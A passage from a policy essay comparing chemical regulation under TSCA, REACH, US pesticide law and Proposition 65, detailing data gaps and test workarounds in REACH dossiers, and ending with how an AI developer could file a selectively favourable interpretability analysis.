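Engler was speaking for a coalition of companies that want Congress to relax the law, and he blames EPA's reviews for the decline. Some of it may have other causes. For example, EPA raised the standard fee for a notice from $2,500 to $37,000, which could deter companies that were unsure whether they would ever make the chemical. But delays are a problem. Bloomberg Law's *EPA, Industry Seek Ways to Speed Chemicals Reviews, Regulations* (2026) describes reviews that routinely exceed the legal limit of 90 days.

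Engler also complains that extra test data neither speed up a review nor save a chemical from restrictions, unless they show that its hazards are low. EPA restricts nearly everything else because somebody might one day use it unsafely, and many customers avoid restricted chemicals, so companies have concluded that testing isn't worth the money. If he is right, Congress gave EPA the power to hold back new chemicals without giving companies much reason to study them. A law that requires evidence before release also has to allow release when the evidence is good.

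Progress on existing chemicals has been slow too. In industry testimony to Congress, White (2026) objected that EPA had found an unreasonable risk in every chemical it had evaluated since the reform. The law tells EPA to start with the chemicals that look most worrying, so a high rate is expected, though EPA may also be too cautious, as White argues. EPA is now rewriting its general rule for these evaluations for the third time, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026).

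Completing an evaluation doesn't by itself restrict anything. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) lists fourteen chemicals for which EPA still has to propose controls. In 2024 EPA banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos still imported into the country, but by mid-2026 the ban was under challenge in the same appeals court that had struck down the earlier rule. A different court sent back EPA's rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because the agency lacked substantial evidence for leaving some kinds of exposure unregulated. EPA now has to defend its decisions against both those who want less regulation and those who want more.

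The Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026) reports that industry wants many amendments to TSCA, while some environmental groups say it is too early to change the law because the courts have barely begun to interpret it.

### Approval first: pesticides

American law is much stricter about pesticides, which are meant to kill living things and are used on food. A company can't sell one until EPA has registered it. Unlike registration under REACH, this requires EPA to judge the evidence before sales begin. EPA must conclude that the product, used according to its label, will not cause unreasonable harm given its benefits. The company pays for the studies, and EPA can choose from more than 100 kinds of test. If EPA later tries to cancel the registration, the company still has to persuade it that the product should stay on the market.

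As a result, EPA knows far more about a typical pesticide than about a typical industrial chemical. But the system has still let through bad evidence. In the 1970s federal investigators discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the largest American testing laboratories, had fabricated results that companies used to support their products. Most of the studies that auditors re-examined were invalid. The government responded by setting standards for laboratory practice and inspecting laboratories, because approval means little if the agency can't trust the data.

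EPA can also register a pesticide on condition that the company supplies a missing study later. In 2003 it registered clothianidin, an insecticide made by Bayer, on condition that the company supply a field study on honeybees. Bayer delivered one, but EPA scientists found it deficient in 2010, after farmers had been using the product for years. Conditional registration gives farmers earlier access to useful products, but in such cases it works much like REACH, because companies can sell a product before they supply the full evidence.

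Old products were a problem here too. Congress told EPA in 1972 to reassess existing pesticides under the new standard, and had to set firmer deadlines in 1988. EPA finished in 2008.

### Warn or show that exposure is low: Proposition 65

California voters adopted Proposition 65 in 1986. Under it, the state keeps a list of about 900 chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. A business with at least ten employees has to warn people before exposing them to a listed chemical, unless it can show that the exposure is low enough. For a carcinogen, that means at most one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. For a chemical that harms reproduction, exposure has to be at least 1,000 times lower than a level with no observable effect.

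The product doesn't need approval before it is sold. Enforcement comes largely from private lawsuits, in which a successful plaintiff can keep a quarter of the penalties and recover legal fees. The plaintiff has to show that people were exposed without a warning. The business then has to prove that the exposure was low, so uncertainty counts against it. Companies therefore had an unusual reason to want the state to publish safe levels, since a definite number would protect them in court.

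The law has led some companies to change their products. In 2008 Frito-Lay and other manufacturers settled a lawsuit by agreeing to reduce their potato chips' levels of acrylamide, a listed chemical that forms during frying. But a warning is cheap, and many businesses would rather post one than measure anything. Californians see so many warnings, including in car parks and hotels, that they have little reason to pay attention to any one of them.

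The burden of proof can also lead to warnings about products that are probably harmless. Roasting coffee creates acrylamide too, and in 2018 a judge found that Starbucks and other sellers had not proved that they qualified for an exemption. The next year the state exempted coffee after concluding that drinking it posed no significant risk of cancer. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that California could not compel warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate, because the claim that it causes cancer was too controversial. A legislature in the United States can therefore place the burden of proof on a company, but can't always make the company warn customers when it fails to meet that burden.

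### Notification, registration and approval

These systems differ most clearly in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Notification gives the regulator a chance to object. Registration requires the company to file specified evidence, and the sale goes ahead unless the regulator finds the file incomplete. If approval is required, the company can't sell the product until the regulator grants it.

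| Law | How it works | Who has to produce evidence | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law on new chemicals, before 2016 | Notification | Mostly EPA | Production can start after 90 days |
| REACH | Registration | The company | Production can start after three weeks |
| US law on new chemicals, since 2016 | Approval | The company supplies what it has, and EPA can order more | The company waits |
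| US pesticide law | Approval | The company | The product stays off the market |
| Proposition 65 | Duty to warn | A company that does not want to warn | Sales continue, but private groups can sue |

A law that required AI developers to file a specified interpretability analysis before release would resemble registration under REACH, particularly if officials only checked that the file was complete. The proposed British certificate is closer to American pesticide law. Both would put the burden of producing evidence on the developer, but they differ in who is harmed when the regulator is slow. The public bears the risk while ECHA takes five years to question a dossier, whereas if EPA takes too long to review a new chemical, the company loses sales and has reason to complain to Congress.

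## Data gaps in REACH dossiers

A REACH registration number shows that a company filled in every required field of its dossier. Somebody has to read the dossier to find out whether those fields contain the legally required data, and ECHA has done this for only a minority of dossiers. Two German government bodies have screened nearly 4,000 more. ECHA and the German bodies both found required data missing from a large share. Published failure rates range from 1% to 91%, mostly because reviewers counted different things and chose their dossiers differently.

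### Counting dossiers and counting endpoints

An endpoint is one property on which REACH requires data, such as toxicity to reproduction. A dossier is non-compliant if the data on any one endpoint fall short, so the failure rate for whole dossiers is usually much higher than the rate for endpoints. If each of *k* endpoints fails with probability *q*, independently of the others, the share of dossiers with at least one failure is

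1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

If a dossier has eight endpoints and each has an independent 10% chance of failing, 57% of dossiers will have at least one failure. Real failures probably cluster, because a company that is careless about one study is likely to be careless about others, which lowers the dossier rate somewhat. Still, the same files can easily have a failure rate near 60% by dossier and near 10% by endpoint.

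ECHA mostly checks dossiers that it already suspects, so problems are probably more common in the dossiers it checks than in the database as a whole.

### ECHA's own checks

By the end of 2013 ECHA had checked 1,130 of the 19,772 registrations that companies submitted for the first deadline, in 2010, according to its *Evaluation under REACH Progress Report 2013* (2014). It found 69% of the checked registrations non-compliant on at least one endpoint it examined. ECHA's director of evaluation, Leena Ylä-Mononen, described these dossiers as "mostly non-randomly selected" in her abstract for a Berlin workshop, BfR's *Mind the Gap* (2015). Most of the checks were also partial, with 809 targeting particular parts of a dossier and 321 covering it overall, according to ECHA's *What does 5% mean?*

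The targeting does not seem to have inflated the result much. Between 2009 and 2013 ECHA also picked 175 dossiers at random, and 122 of them (70%) needed more information. In its other checks in those years, 766 out of 1,173 (65%) did. The rate was slightly higher for the random dossiers, probably because ECHA examined them thoroughly, whereas a targeted check often covered only one or two endpoints.

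ECHA warned that its checks were not a representative sample of the whole database. That warning applies less to the 175 dossiers chosen at random, although the sample is so small that the true rate could easily be seven percentage points higher or lower. Even so, most of the dossiers ECHA had received by then probably had at least one gap.

A company may have information that is missing from its dossier. ECHA counts a dossier as non-compliant when it sends the company a draft decision asking for information. Of the 280 such cases that ended in 2013, 121 closed because the company updated its dossier before ECHA adopted a final decision. A new long-term animal study takes much longer than the time between a draft and a final decision, so these companies probably already had the data, or a good reason for leaving a test out, but hadn't put it in the dossier. Some of the missing information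 was very basic. In 43 of the 159 final decisions it adopted that year, ECHA asked exactly what the substance was made of.

ECHA's *Evaluation under REACH* (2018), a review of its first ten years of checking, breaks the results down by how much of the substance a company makes or imports:

| Tonnes a year per company | Dossiers checked by the end of 2017 | With at least one gap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
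| 1,000 or more | 1,350 | 934 | 69% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 430 | 332 | 77% |
| 10 to 100 | 71 | 45 | 63% |
| 1 to 10 | 101 | 31 | 31% |
| All | 1,952 | 1,342 | 69% |

The smallest registrations did best, but the law requires far fewer studies for them, so they have fewer chances to fail. Their results therefore don't show that their makers were more careful.

From 2014 ECHA concentrated on substances that might be especially dangerous and to which people or the environment had significant exposure. It also began to examine more of each dossier, particularly the expensive long-term studies. Before the change a typical decision contained one or two requests for data, and by 2017 the average was five. The share of checks that ended in a request has varied a good deal:

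| Year | Checks | Led to a request for more data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 928 | 566 | 61% |
| 2016 | 184 | 168 | 91% |
| 2017 | 222 | 151 | 68% |
| 2018 | 286 | 211 | 74% |
| 2020 | 271 | 240 | 89% |

The 2016 figures are from that year's edition of ECHA's *Evaluation under REACH*, the 2018 figures from the Food Packaging Forum's account of an ECHA press release, and the 2020 figures from CIRS Group's *2020 Compliance Check Results*. ECHA had become better at choosing deficient dossiers and was checking more endpoints in each, so the rise after 2013 is not evidence that dossiers were getting worse.

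In 2016, the failure rate per check was much higher than the rate per endpoint. ECHA asked for more data in 91% of its checks. Those checks covered more than 1,200 endpoints that call for advanced studies of health or environmental effects, and ECHA made 550 requests about such endpoints. If each request concerned a different endpoint, fewer than half of these endpoints failed, even though ECHA had chosen the dossiers because it expected problems.

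The gaps are often in the studies that matter most for safety. Of the 2,582 requests ECHA had made in its decisions by the end of 2017, 37% concerned human health and 26% concerned effects on wildlife or what happens to the substance in the environment. Among health studies, companies most often lacked the one on harm to unborn offspring, which can show that a substance is of very high concern. Only 7% of the requests were about physical and chemical properties such as solubility in water.

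### The German studies

ECHA's figures describe the dossiers it chose to check. For a broader view, the German Environment Agency (UBA) had the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) screen dossiers in bulk. *REACH Compliance* (Springer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2015) covers dossiers for substances that were already on the market before REACH and that companies made or imported in quantities of at least 1,000 tonnes a year. The screening reached a result for 1,814 dossiers.

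The researchers used a decision tree to assess each of eight requirements. Three concerned human health: damage to genes, the effects of repeated doses, and harm to reproduction. The other five were biological breakdown, non-biological breakdown, build-up in living things, toxicity to wildlife, and environmental exposure. In 58% of the dossiers, at least one requirement was not met, and most of these dossiers failed only one or two. Another 42% had no clear failures, but the researchers could not reach a decision on at least one requirement, and only one dossier met all eight.

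That last result is weak evidence about the quality of the data. The screening could not assess most adaptations, the legally permitted replacements for standard tests, and classed them as "complex". Since nearly every company used some adaptations, nearly every dossier was bound to miss a perfect score. The researchers presented more informative rates for individual endpoints at the Berlin workshop. Depending on the endpoint, between 3% and 28% of the dossiers failed, and between 43% and 82% were undecided.

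*REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Maul and colleagues, 2017) examined many of the adaptations in the same 1,814 dossiers. This settled many undecided cases, some in the companies' favour and some against them. On one endpoint, 61% of dossiers now failed, so at least 61% had a gap somewhere, slightly more than the original 58%.

They also compared the material laboratories had tested with the substance the company had registered. In a random sample, the two did not match in 28% of the key studies, even after the researchers excluded studies that openly used data on a different substance. Some companies may have meant to borrow data from a similar chemical and forgotten to declare it. Others may have submitted evidence about the wrong material.

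*REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Menz and colleagues, 2020) has the best sample. It covers 2,053 dossiers that ECHA had received by March 2017 for substances registered at 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year. In a first screening of all the dossiers, between 1% and 25% failed, depending on the endpoint. The study then examined the adaptations in 500 of the dossiers, drawn at random.

| Dossiers | Passed, by endpoint | Failed, by endpoint | Undecided, by endpoint |
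|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes or more, first screening | 4–45% | 3–28% | 43–82% |
| 1,000 tonnes or more, after a closer look | 19–56% | 12–61% | 12–61% |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes, random sample | 14–57% (average 45%) | 9–46% (average 24%) | 11–76% (average 31%) |

The average failure rate per endpoint in the random sample is presumably between 24%, if every undecided case was acceptable, and 55%, if none was. Of the adaptations the researchers could decide, slightly more passed than failed, though the undecided ones may be harder cases.

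Reproductive toxicity had the lowest failure rate, 9%, but only because the researchers could not reach a conclusion on 76% of the dossiers. Toxicity to wildlife had the highest, 46%, so at least that share of the dossiers had at least one gap. Given the sample of 500, the 46% figure is accurate to within about four percentage points.

Oertel and colleagues say their methods are not comparable with ECHA's compliance check, so these results are not equivalent to official findings. In one respect they were more lenient, because they judged most adaptations on their form rather than their scientific quality. A company could pass by giving the right kind of justification, even if an expert would have rejected the reasoning.

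### The industry's reply

The German chemical industry association, VCI (2015), said the criticism that followed the first German study was largely unjustified. It accepted that authorities should punish companies that deliberately file empty or incomplete dossiers, but thought the existing penalties were sufficient. In Germany these include up to two years in prison for giving incorrect or incomplete information in a dossier.

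VCI mainly objected that the researchers judged the dossiers by the versions of ECHA's guidance and software in force in March 2014. Companies had prepared their dossiers for the 2010 deadline, when much of that guidance and software was still under development. Newer software had fields that did not exist in 2010, so those fields could be empty through no fault of the company. VCI also argued that automated screening could not apply such complicated rules properly and missed information that companies had entered elsewhere, for instance in the safety report.

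Some of this criticism is fair. Springer and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage that VCI quotes, that their screening did not separate formal mistakes from problems with the content. They accepted a test only if the company had stated that it followed a recognised guideline or something comparable, and this rule contributed to 19% to 27% of the failures. Many of those tests were probably older, and a closer reading might have shown that they were adequate.

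VCI's strongest objection was that REACH tells companies to avoid animal tests where they can, yet a dossier that did so could not be rated "compliant". The later German studies largely dealt with this by examining the adaptations. More dossiers passed as a result, which supports VCI's objection, but more failed too. German screening software is also unlikely to explain the gaps ECHA found in 70% of the dossiers it checked at random, because ECHA's staff read those dossiers themselves.

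At the workshop, Tony Musu of the European Trade Union Confederation drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, saying that ECHA relied too much on encouragement and too little on penalties. Workers rely on safety data sheets that companies base on their own hazard data, so a gap in a dossier can mean nobody tells a worker to wear gloves. Edgar Leibold of the chemical company BASF thought the many updates and decision letters showed that REACH was working.

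### What companies did file

Despite the gaps, authorities have far more data than before. According to ECHA, 12,242 companies had filed about 65,000 dossiers covering 17,143 substances by the end of 2017. Of those substances, 2,495 were on the market in quantities above 1,000 tonnes a year.

The quality of the data has probably improved too, though no single figure proves it. In the German random sample, an average of 45% of dossiers passed on each endpoint. The Commission's 1999 study found basic public data for less than 20% of high-volume chemicals, even though it looked at higher tonnages and a less demanding list of studies. A dossier with a gap on one endpoint may still contain good data on the other seven. An authority that needs to know whether a substance builds up in fish can use the data on that endpoint even if the fertility study is missing.

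### How long a full check would take

By the end of 2025 ECHA had checked 16,100 registrations, or 23.5% of the total, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026). That implies a total of about 68,500, with 52,400 still unchecked. The checks that ECHA carried out in 2025 covered almost 1,200 registrations. At that rate the rest would take

52,400 / 1,200 ≈ 44 years.

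The estimate depends heavily on which year's rate is used. ECHA's checks covered almost 2,000 registrations in 2024, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*, and at that rate the estimate falls to 26 years. But the running total rose by only about 600 in 2025, from 15,500 to 16,100. Perhaps half of the registrations covered in 2025 had already been checked before. If only first-time checks count, the remainder would take nearly 90 years.

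One check can cover many registrations because companies that register the same substance normally share their hazard data. ECHA used to contact only the lead registrant about a problem, but in 2019 it started sending its decisions to everyone who had registered the substance. Its 301 checks that year covered almost 3,000 dossiers, Industria Chimica reported. ECHA had checked only about 2,700 dossiers in all the years before. According to JD Supra, the total had reached roughly 15,000 by the end of 2023, or 21% of full registrations, which met the new legal minimum of 20%. ECHA could hardly have met that minimum if each check had still counted as one dossier.

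Counting this way is reasonable for the shared data, since one new study on fertility fills the same gap for every company. It works less well for data that each company reports separately, such as how its customers use the substance. The companies in a joint registration may not all be selling the same substance. For substances with several main constituents, Oertel and colleagues found that 24% of the member dossiers either belonged in a different group or did not adequately show they were in the right one.

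ECHA's coverage looks smaller when counted in substances instead of registrations. The 16,100 registrations cover 2,380 substances, less than 14% of those registered by the end of 2017, and companies have registered more since.

ECHA ranks substances by concern, so it should reach a suspected carcinogen in household products long before an obscure chemical that one factory uses in a closed system. By the end of 2025 it had checked over 30% of the substances that companies had registered before 2019 at more than 100 tonnes a year. Ranking is a sensible use of limited staff, but it depends partly on the dossiers themselves. If a company has left out the study that would reveal a hazard, its substance may look less urgent than it is. ECHA tries to allow for this by treating an unclear hazard profile as a reason to look more closely, and it picks some dossiers at random so that no company can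 be sure of avoiding a check.

By the end of 2017, ECHA had checked 1.5% of the dossiers for 1 to 10 tonnes a year, so companies with small volumes have faced little risk of being checked.

### Attempts to close the gaps

Most companies supply the missing data once ECHA requires it. In 2017 ECHA followed up on 756 endpoints where it had found a gap or a company had proposed a test, and 639 of them (85%) by then met the requirements. Companies usually get two or three years to carry out the studies and update their dossiers.

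If the company does not comply, ECHA sends a statement to the national authorities, which alone can impose penalties. ECHA had sent 207 of these statements by the end of 2017, and 69 of those cases were still open. ECHA can withdraw a registration number in some cases, such as when it still can't identify the substance after asking the company, but a company that has only failed to submit a required study keeps its number. Musu wanted ECHA to withdraw the numbers of very poor dossiers and to publish the names of companies that did not comply.

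In 2019 ECHA prepared an action plan instead. CIRS's *ECHA is to Improve the Compliance of Registration Dossiers* describes a commitment to screen every registered substance by 2027. ECHA would then check the dossiers of all substances that have hazardous properties or for which it needs more data to judge the risk. Screening is much quicker than checking because it only sorts substances by whether they need further attention. In 2020 ECHA screened 1,900 substances and checked 258. It could therefore meet the 2027 target and still have many dossiers left to check.

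ECHA's June 2026 report on how REACH worked between 2021 and 2025 found that dossiers and compliance checks had improved, but that many substances were still waiting for a full evaluation (EU Transition Pathways Platform, *Five years on*, 2026). The remaining problems include the availability and quality of data and companies' failure to update their registrations on time (SpecialChem, *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP*, 2026). In 2018 ECHA's executive director had already written that companies had never updated a large part of the dossiers since first submitting them, and wondered whether they had enough incentive to do so.

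The European Commission had considered a stronger incentive in its plans for revising REACH. Registrations would have been valid for ten years instead of indefinitely, so companies would have had to review their dossiers at least once a decade. ECHA would also have gained a broader power to revoke registrations, so a company that ignored a request for data could have lost the right to sell the substance. These changes would have applied the "no data, no market" rule after registration as well as before it.

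The Commission announced the revision in 2020 and then postponed it several times. In September 2025 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of the Commission's proposals, rejected a first version. On 27 April 2026 Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not go ahead with it. According to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), she argued that it was wrong to reopen the law when companies needed legal certainty. The Commission no longer appears to be considering changes to the registration procedure.

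The Commission can still amend the technical annexes of REACH without the Parliament, and might do so to require more data on substances made in small quantities. The Council of the EU also mentions updating the data requirements to cover newly defined hazard classes. Either change would require companies to provide data on more endpoints, but ECHA's powers to act on missing data would stay the same.

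## How companies met REACH requirements without the required tests

A dossier can legally lack a required study. REACH allows tests on vertebrate animals only as a last resort, so companies may omit or replace most standard tests if they can justify it. ECHA's *Third report under Article 117(3) of REACH* covered 6,290 substances in 2017, and for 89% of them companies had used an alternative to an animal study on at least one endpoint. Some of these adaptations are scientifically sound, but for others the company gives only a sentence or two on why it did not want to do the test.

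### What the law accepts instead of a test

The most common adaptation is read-across, which predicts a substance's properties from data on a similar one. The company has to show that the two substances have similar structures and that, because of this, their properties are likely to be similar or follow a regular pattern. It also needs an adequate study of the similar substance.

In the second part of the German project, Oertel, Maul and colleagues found that companies often left out one of these elements. In 220 of the 812 read-across cases they examined for the effects of repeated doses, companies did not explain why the substances were similar. In 355 of the 635 cases for fertility, companies borrowed only a short or preliminary study, although the law required one covering two generations. One company argued that its substance was harmless to fertility because a study of n-hexane had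 found no effect, but the EU classifies n-hexane as suspected of damaging fertility.

A weight-of-evidence argument combines several independent sources, none of which would be enough alone. Together they must support a conclusion about the endpoint, and the company must document each one. In 22 cases concerning damage to genes, companies seemed to make this kind of argument but did not include in the dossier the studies they mentioned.

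A company can also use a computer model that predicts a property from a molecule's structure. The model must be scientifically valid and cover that type of molecule, and the prediction must be good enough to classify the substance or assess its risk. Oertel, Maul and colleagues found that companies often failed to justify or document their predictions properly.

Waivers let a company leave out a test altogether. To claim that exposure is too low to matter, a company generally has to show that exposure is absent or insignificant, work out a safe level from existing data, and show that exposure always stays well below that level. Almost a third of the exposure waivers for studies of harm to unborn offspring failed the German check, mostly because the company had addressed only the first of these requirements. Waivers for technical impossibility failed much less often, because it is hard to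 dispute an obstacle such as a substance catching fire on contact with water.

Many companies cited no legal exemption. In 203 cases they left out the fertility study on the grounds that smaller studies had found no toxicity. The law does not accept this reason, because smaller studies can miss effects on fertility. A few companies wrote that their substance was similar to rock and therefore not toxic to reproduction, which may well be true of some minerals, but the company still has to show it.

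### How often companies used adaptations, and how often they failed

ECHA's *The use of alternatives to testing on animals for the REACH Regulation* (2023) covers 12,439 substances. CIRS's *ECHA releases sixth REACH report on animal testing alternatives* gives the figures from the next edition, published in June 2026. The percentages are averages across all substances and the parts of the dossier that ECHA analysed:

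| How companies met the requirement | By July 2022 | By July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the substance itself | 30.9% | 31.9% |
| Read-across | 22.8% | 24.4% |
| Waiver | 7.1% | 6.4% |
| Weight of evidence | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Computer prediction | 2.8% | 2.7% |

These figures understate how much companies rely on adaptations, because in 28.8% of the 2022 cases the law didn't require any data. Without those cases, the share of adaptations is

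(22.8 + 7.1 + 4.1 + 2.8) / (100 − 28.8) ≈ 52%,

compared with 43% for tests. Companies use adaptations most for the substances they sell in the largest quantities. Above 1,000 tonnes a year adaptations outnumber tests by 59% to 33%, while below 10 tonnes tests are slightly ahead. ECHA takes this as a sign that companies treat animal testing as a last resort. But the long animal studies required at high tonnages are also the most expensive, so companies that only wanted to save money would produce the same pattern.

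ECHA gives no overall rejection rate in the 2023 report, though it says that adaptations "often fail to comply with the legal requirements". The German project has figures for substances above 1,000 tonnes. Oertel, Maul and colleagues took the cases that the first screening had left undecided and checked whether the adaptations met the law's formal criteria:

| Endpoint | Dossiers | Met the criteria | Failed | Undecided |
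|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to genes | 653 | 57% | 32% | 11% |
| Effects of repeated doses | 850 | 39% | 40% | 21% |
| Harm to unborn offspring | 917 | 21% | 51% | 28% |
| Fertility | 1,133 | 21% | 43% | 36% |

As in the later German study, a dossier could pass based only on its form. ECHA also judges the science when it checks a dossier, and companies can challenge its decision before the agency's independent Board of Appeal.

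### The case of butyl glycollate

In 2010 the chemical company Celanese registered butyl glycollate, a paint solvent, at 1,000 tonnes or more a year. ECHA later found that the dossier lacked a study of harm to unborn offspring in a second species and a study following animals and their young through a generation. Celanese proposed to predict the results from data on ethylene glycol, which is used as antifreeze. The body turns both chemicals into glycolic acid, so Celanese argued that they should have the same effects.

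ECHA's staff at first found this plausible. The Danish authority objected that the justification was insufficient, and in July 2017 ECHA gave Celanese until January 2020 to supply the two studies or a better argument. Four days before the deadline, Celanese filed a new version of the read-across. It included a laboratory experiment in which rat liver tissue broke down half of the butyl glycollate in 24 minutes. ECHA rejected the argument a year later, and Celanese appealed.

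*Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2022) describes a dispute over what happens before the solvent, butyl glycollate, breaks down. Both sides agreed that it was structurally similar to ethylene glycol in the relevant sense, because the two chemicals had a common breakdown product. But if intact butyl glycollate circulates in the body, it may have effects that no study of ethylene glycol could reveal. Its half-life is 24 minutes, so about 18% remains after one hour and 3% after two. In the missing studies, animals would receive repeated doses, each exposing them to the intact chemical.

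Celanese replied that a living liver works faster than liver tissue in a dish. The Board accepted that this was possible, but none of the studies Celanese cited had tested butyl glycollate. At best, they supported a half-life between 2 and 24 minutes. Celanese also pointed to an existing study of butyl glycollate in pregnant rats, but this could not replace a study in a second species. Researchers kill the pregnant rats before they give birth in such studies, so it also provided no information about the growth of the young.

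Celanese complained that ECHA was demanding proof of zero exposure. The Board interpreted the decision as requiring only that exposure to the intact chemical be too low to matter, and it dismissed the appeal in August 2022. By then the solvent had been registered for almost twelve years, and the dossier still lacked both studies. ECHA set no new deadline because the old one had passed and it was now up to the national authorities to consider penalties.

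It would be hard to call this fraud, since Celanese paid for a new experiment and even ECHA had thought the idea reasonable. But although the argument eventually failed, it postponed two expensive studies for years.

### Other ways to avoid a test

Some companies submitted studies of the wrong material. In the German sample, this was true of 49% of the main studies of substances with a variable composition, such as petroleum products, compared with less than 20% for well-defined substances. The difference suggests that many of these errors were honest mistakes. Two batches of a petroleum product are rarely identical, and Oertel, Maul and colleagues considered ECHA's guidance on what to test unclear. A company could still exploit the confusion by testing the cleanest batch or the least worrying ingredient.

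A company can also claim that a substance is an intermediate, meaning that it is made only to be turned into other chemicals. A company that keeps an intermediate strictly contained often has to submit only the data it already has. The claim is false if the substance ends up in a product or workers handle it in the open. ECHA's reports on alternatives leave out substances registered only as intermediates, so they can't show how often this happens.

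REACH requires more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year, which gives companies a reason to stay just below a threshold. The law counts each legal entity separately, so a corporate group might also divide its imports among subsidiaries. Neither is illegal if the figures are true, and a company may be below a threshold only because it has no more customers. A regulator could look for an unusual number of companies just below each threshold. If there were many at 95 to 99 tonnes and few at 100 to 105, the rule would probably be affecting how much companies sell or how they report it.

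The easiest approach is to leave a dossier unchanged. Companies are supposed to update their registrations when tonnages or uses change, or when they learn of new hazards. In *Ongoing Dossier Updates Seen As Big REACH For Industry*, Hammon reports that a study for ECHA found many companies did not know about this duty, were unsure who was responsible for it or lacked the resources. These excuses are believable, particularly for small firms, but less so for a large company with a compliance department.

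Stopping production does not cancel a data request that ECHA has already made. The Italian company Polynt had until 3 January 2019 to supply a 90-day toxicity study, and on that day it filed a revised read-across instead. ECHA told the company in February that this was inadequate. In May Polynt reported that it had stopped making the substance, and it later explained that a fire had closed its supplier's plant. ECHA's Board of Appeal held that Polynt still owed the data (*Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency*, 2021). Otherwise a company could sell a substance for years and withdraw it when the study fell due. Nothing in the decision suggests that Polynt planned this.

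### Gaming or honest mistakes?

In its 2018 review, the European Commission gave two main reasons for inadequate dossiers. Companies have a duty to avoid animal testing, which may push them towards alternatives even when these are unjustified, and they assess hazards differently from the authorities.

Pressure to avoid animal tests cannot fully explain the German data. The Commission's *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (2026) commits the EU to ending these tests as soon as possible, but companies also often replaced the basic tests for genetic damage, which use bacteria or cells in a dish. Such tests accounted for 89% of the adaptations that decided whether a dossier passed on that endpoint. Replacing them saved money but spared few animals. Companies may also have grouped similar chemicals and applied all the old data to every member of the group,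 which would be sensible if the chemicals really were alike.

There is also good evidence of real disagreement. ECHA and Denmark initially differed over butyl glycollate, and companies sometimes win their appeals. In May 2026 the Board of Appeal ruled that ECHA had no legal basis for the way it had demanded a study of brain development from the chemical company LANXESS, according to Freyr's *European Chemicals Agency ECHA Board of Appeal upholds appeal in developmental neurotoxicity*. But a company that gives no reason for thinking two substances are similar is not in a scientific disagreement with the authorities.

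Oertel, Maul and colleagues found that 85% of the adaptations companies used for genetic damage, reduced fertility and harm to unborn offspring supported a conclusion of no hazard, while 4% supported a conclusion of hazard. This imbalance is less worrying than it looks, because many substances are probably harmless in these respects, and a company may not need another study to prove that a substance is toxic to reproduction if the EU has already classified it that way.

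Comparing rejected predictions with the tests companies later carried out would be the best way to tell gaming from honest error. Suppose ECHA rejected predictions that certain substances were harmless to unborn offspring, and then received animal studies of those substances. If the studies showed harm more often than studies of comparable substances that companies had tested from the start, companies had probably been using read-across for substances they were worried about. If they showed harm less often, most of the predictions were probably right but badly argued.

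Other evidence would help assess the Commission's second cause. ECHA could give the same read-across arguments to independent toxicologists without telling them who wrote each argument or what ECHA had decided. If the toxicologists were divided, the disagreement would be real, but if nearly all of them rejected an argument, the company should have known it was weak. It would also help to know whether weak adaptations come disproportionately from a few companies or consultants, and whether the same companies submit new arguments just before each deadline.

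Until someone does this work, cost-cutting and carelessness explain the published record better than deliberate concealment does. One excuse compared a company's product to a rock, and a company trying to hide a hazard would presumably have prepared a more convincing one.

### Industrial Bio-Test and Good Laboratory Practice

Concealment does happen, and the best-known case in toxicology is Industrial Bio-Test, a laboratory whose fabricated results companies used to support their pesticides. At its height it did more than a third of the toxicology testing in the United States. In 1976 Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the Food and Drug Administration, became suspicious of one of its rat studies. Investigators found that many animals had died in filthy conditions, partly because a faulty watering system soaked their cages. The laboratory's records used the abbreviation TBD for animals "too badly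 decomposed" to examine. Staff replaced some dead rats with new ones without recording it, and reported measurements that nobody had made.

Regulators had to work out which approved products depended on the laboratory's studies, and companies had to repeat many of those studies. In 1983 a jury convicted three of the laboratory's former managers of fraud.

The laboratory standards that followed are called Good Laboratory Practice, and the Food and Drug Administration issued its version in 1978. They require every study to have a written plan and a named director responsible for it. A quality unit that takes no part in the study inspects the work, and the laboratory must keep its raw data and specimens so that government inspectors can compare them with the final report. The OECD adopted similar principles in 1981, and REACH requires new toxicity tests to follow them.

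These rules make it much harder to fabricate animal data, but they do little to prevent a company from relying on a genuine study of the wrong thing. Celanese defended its rabbit study of ethylene glycol by arguing that a reputable laboratory had followed Good Laboratory Practice. The Board didn't need to consider this argument, because Celanese had not shown that results for ethylene glycol applied to butyl glycollate.

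### The same openings in an interpretability filing

An AI developer could likewise file an analysis that was accurate in every detail and still misleading, most easily by choosing favourable examples. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google. Within one collection of text, the sentences often had an obvious theme, so the neuron seemed to represent a single concept. In another collection, the same neuron seemed to represent something else. A developer could report whichever theme sounded safer, or could try only one collection and honestly believe the result. Letting the regulator choose the text would address both problems.

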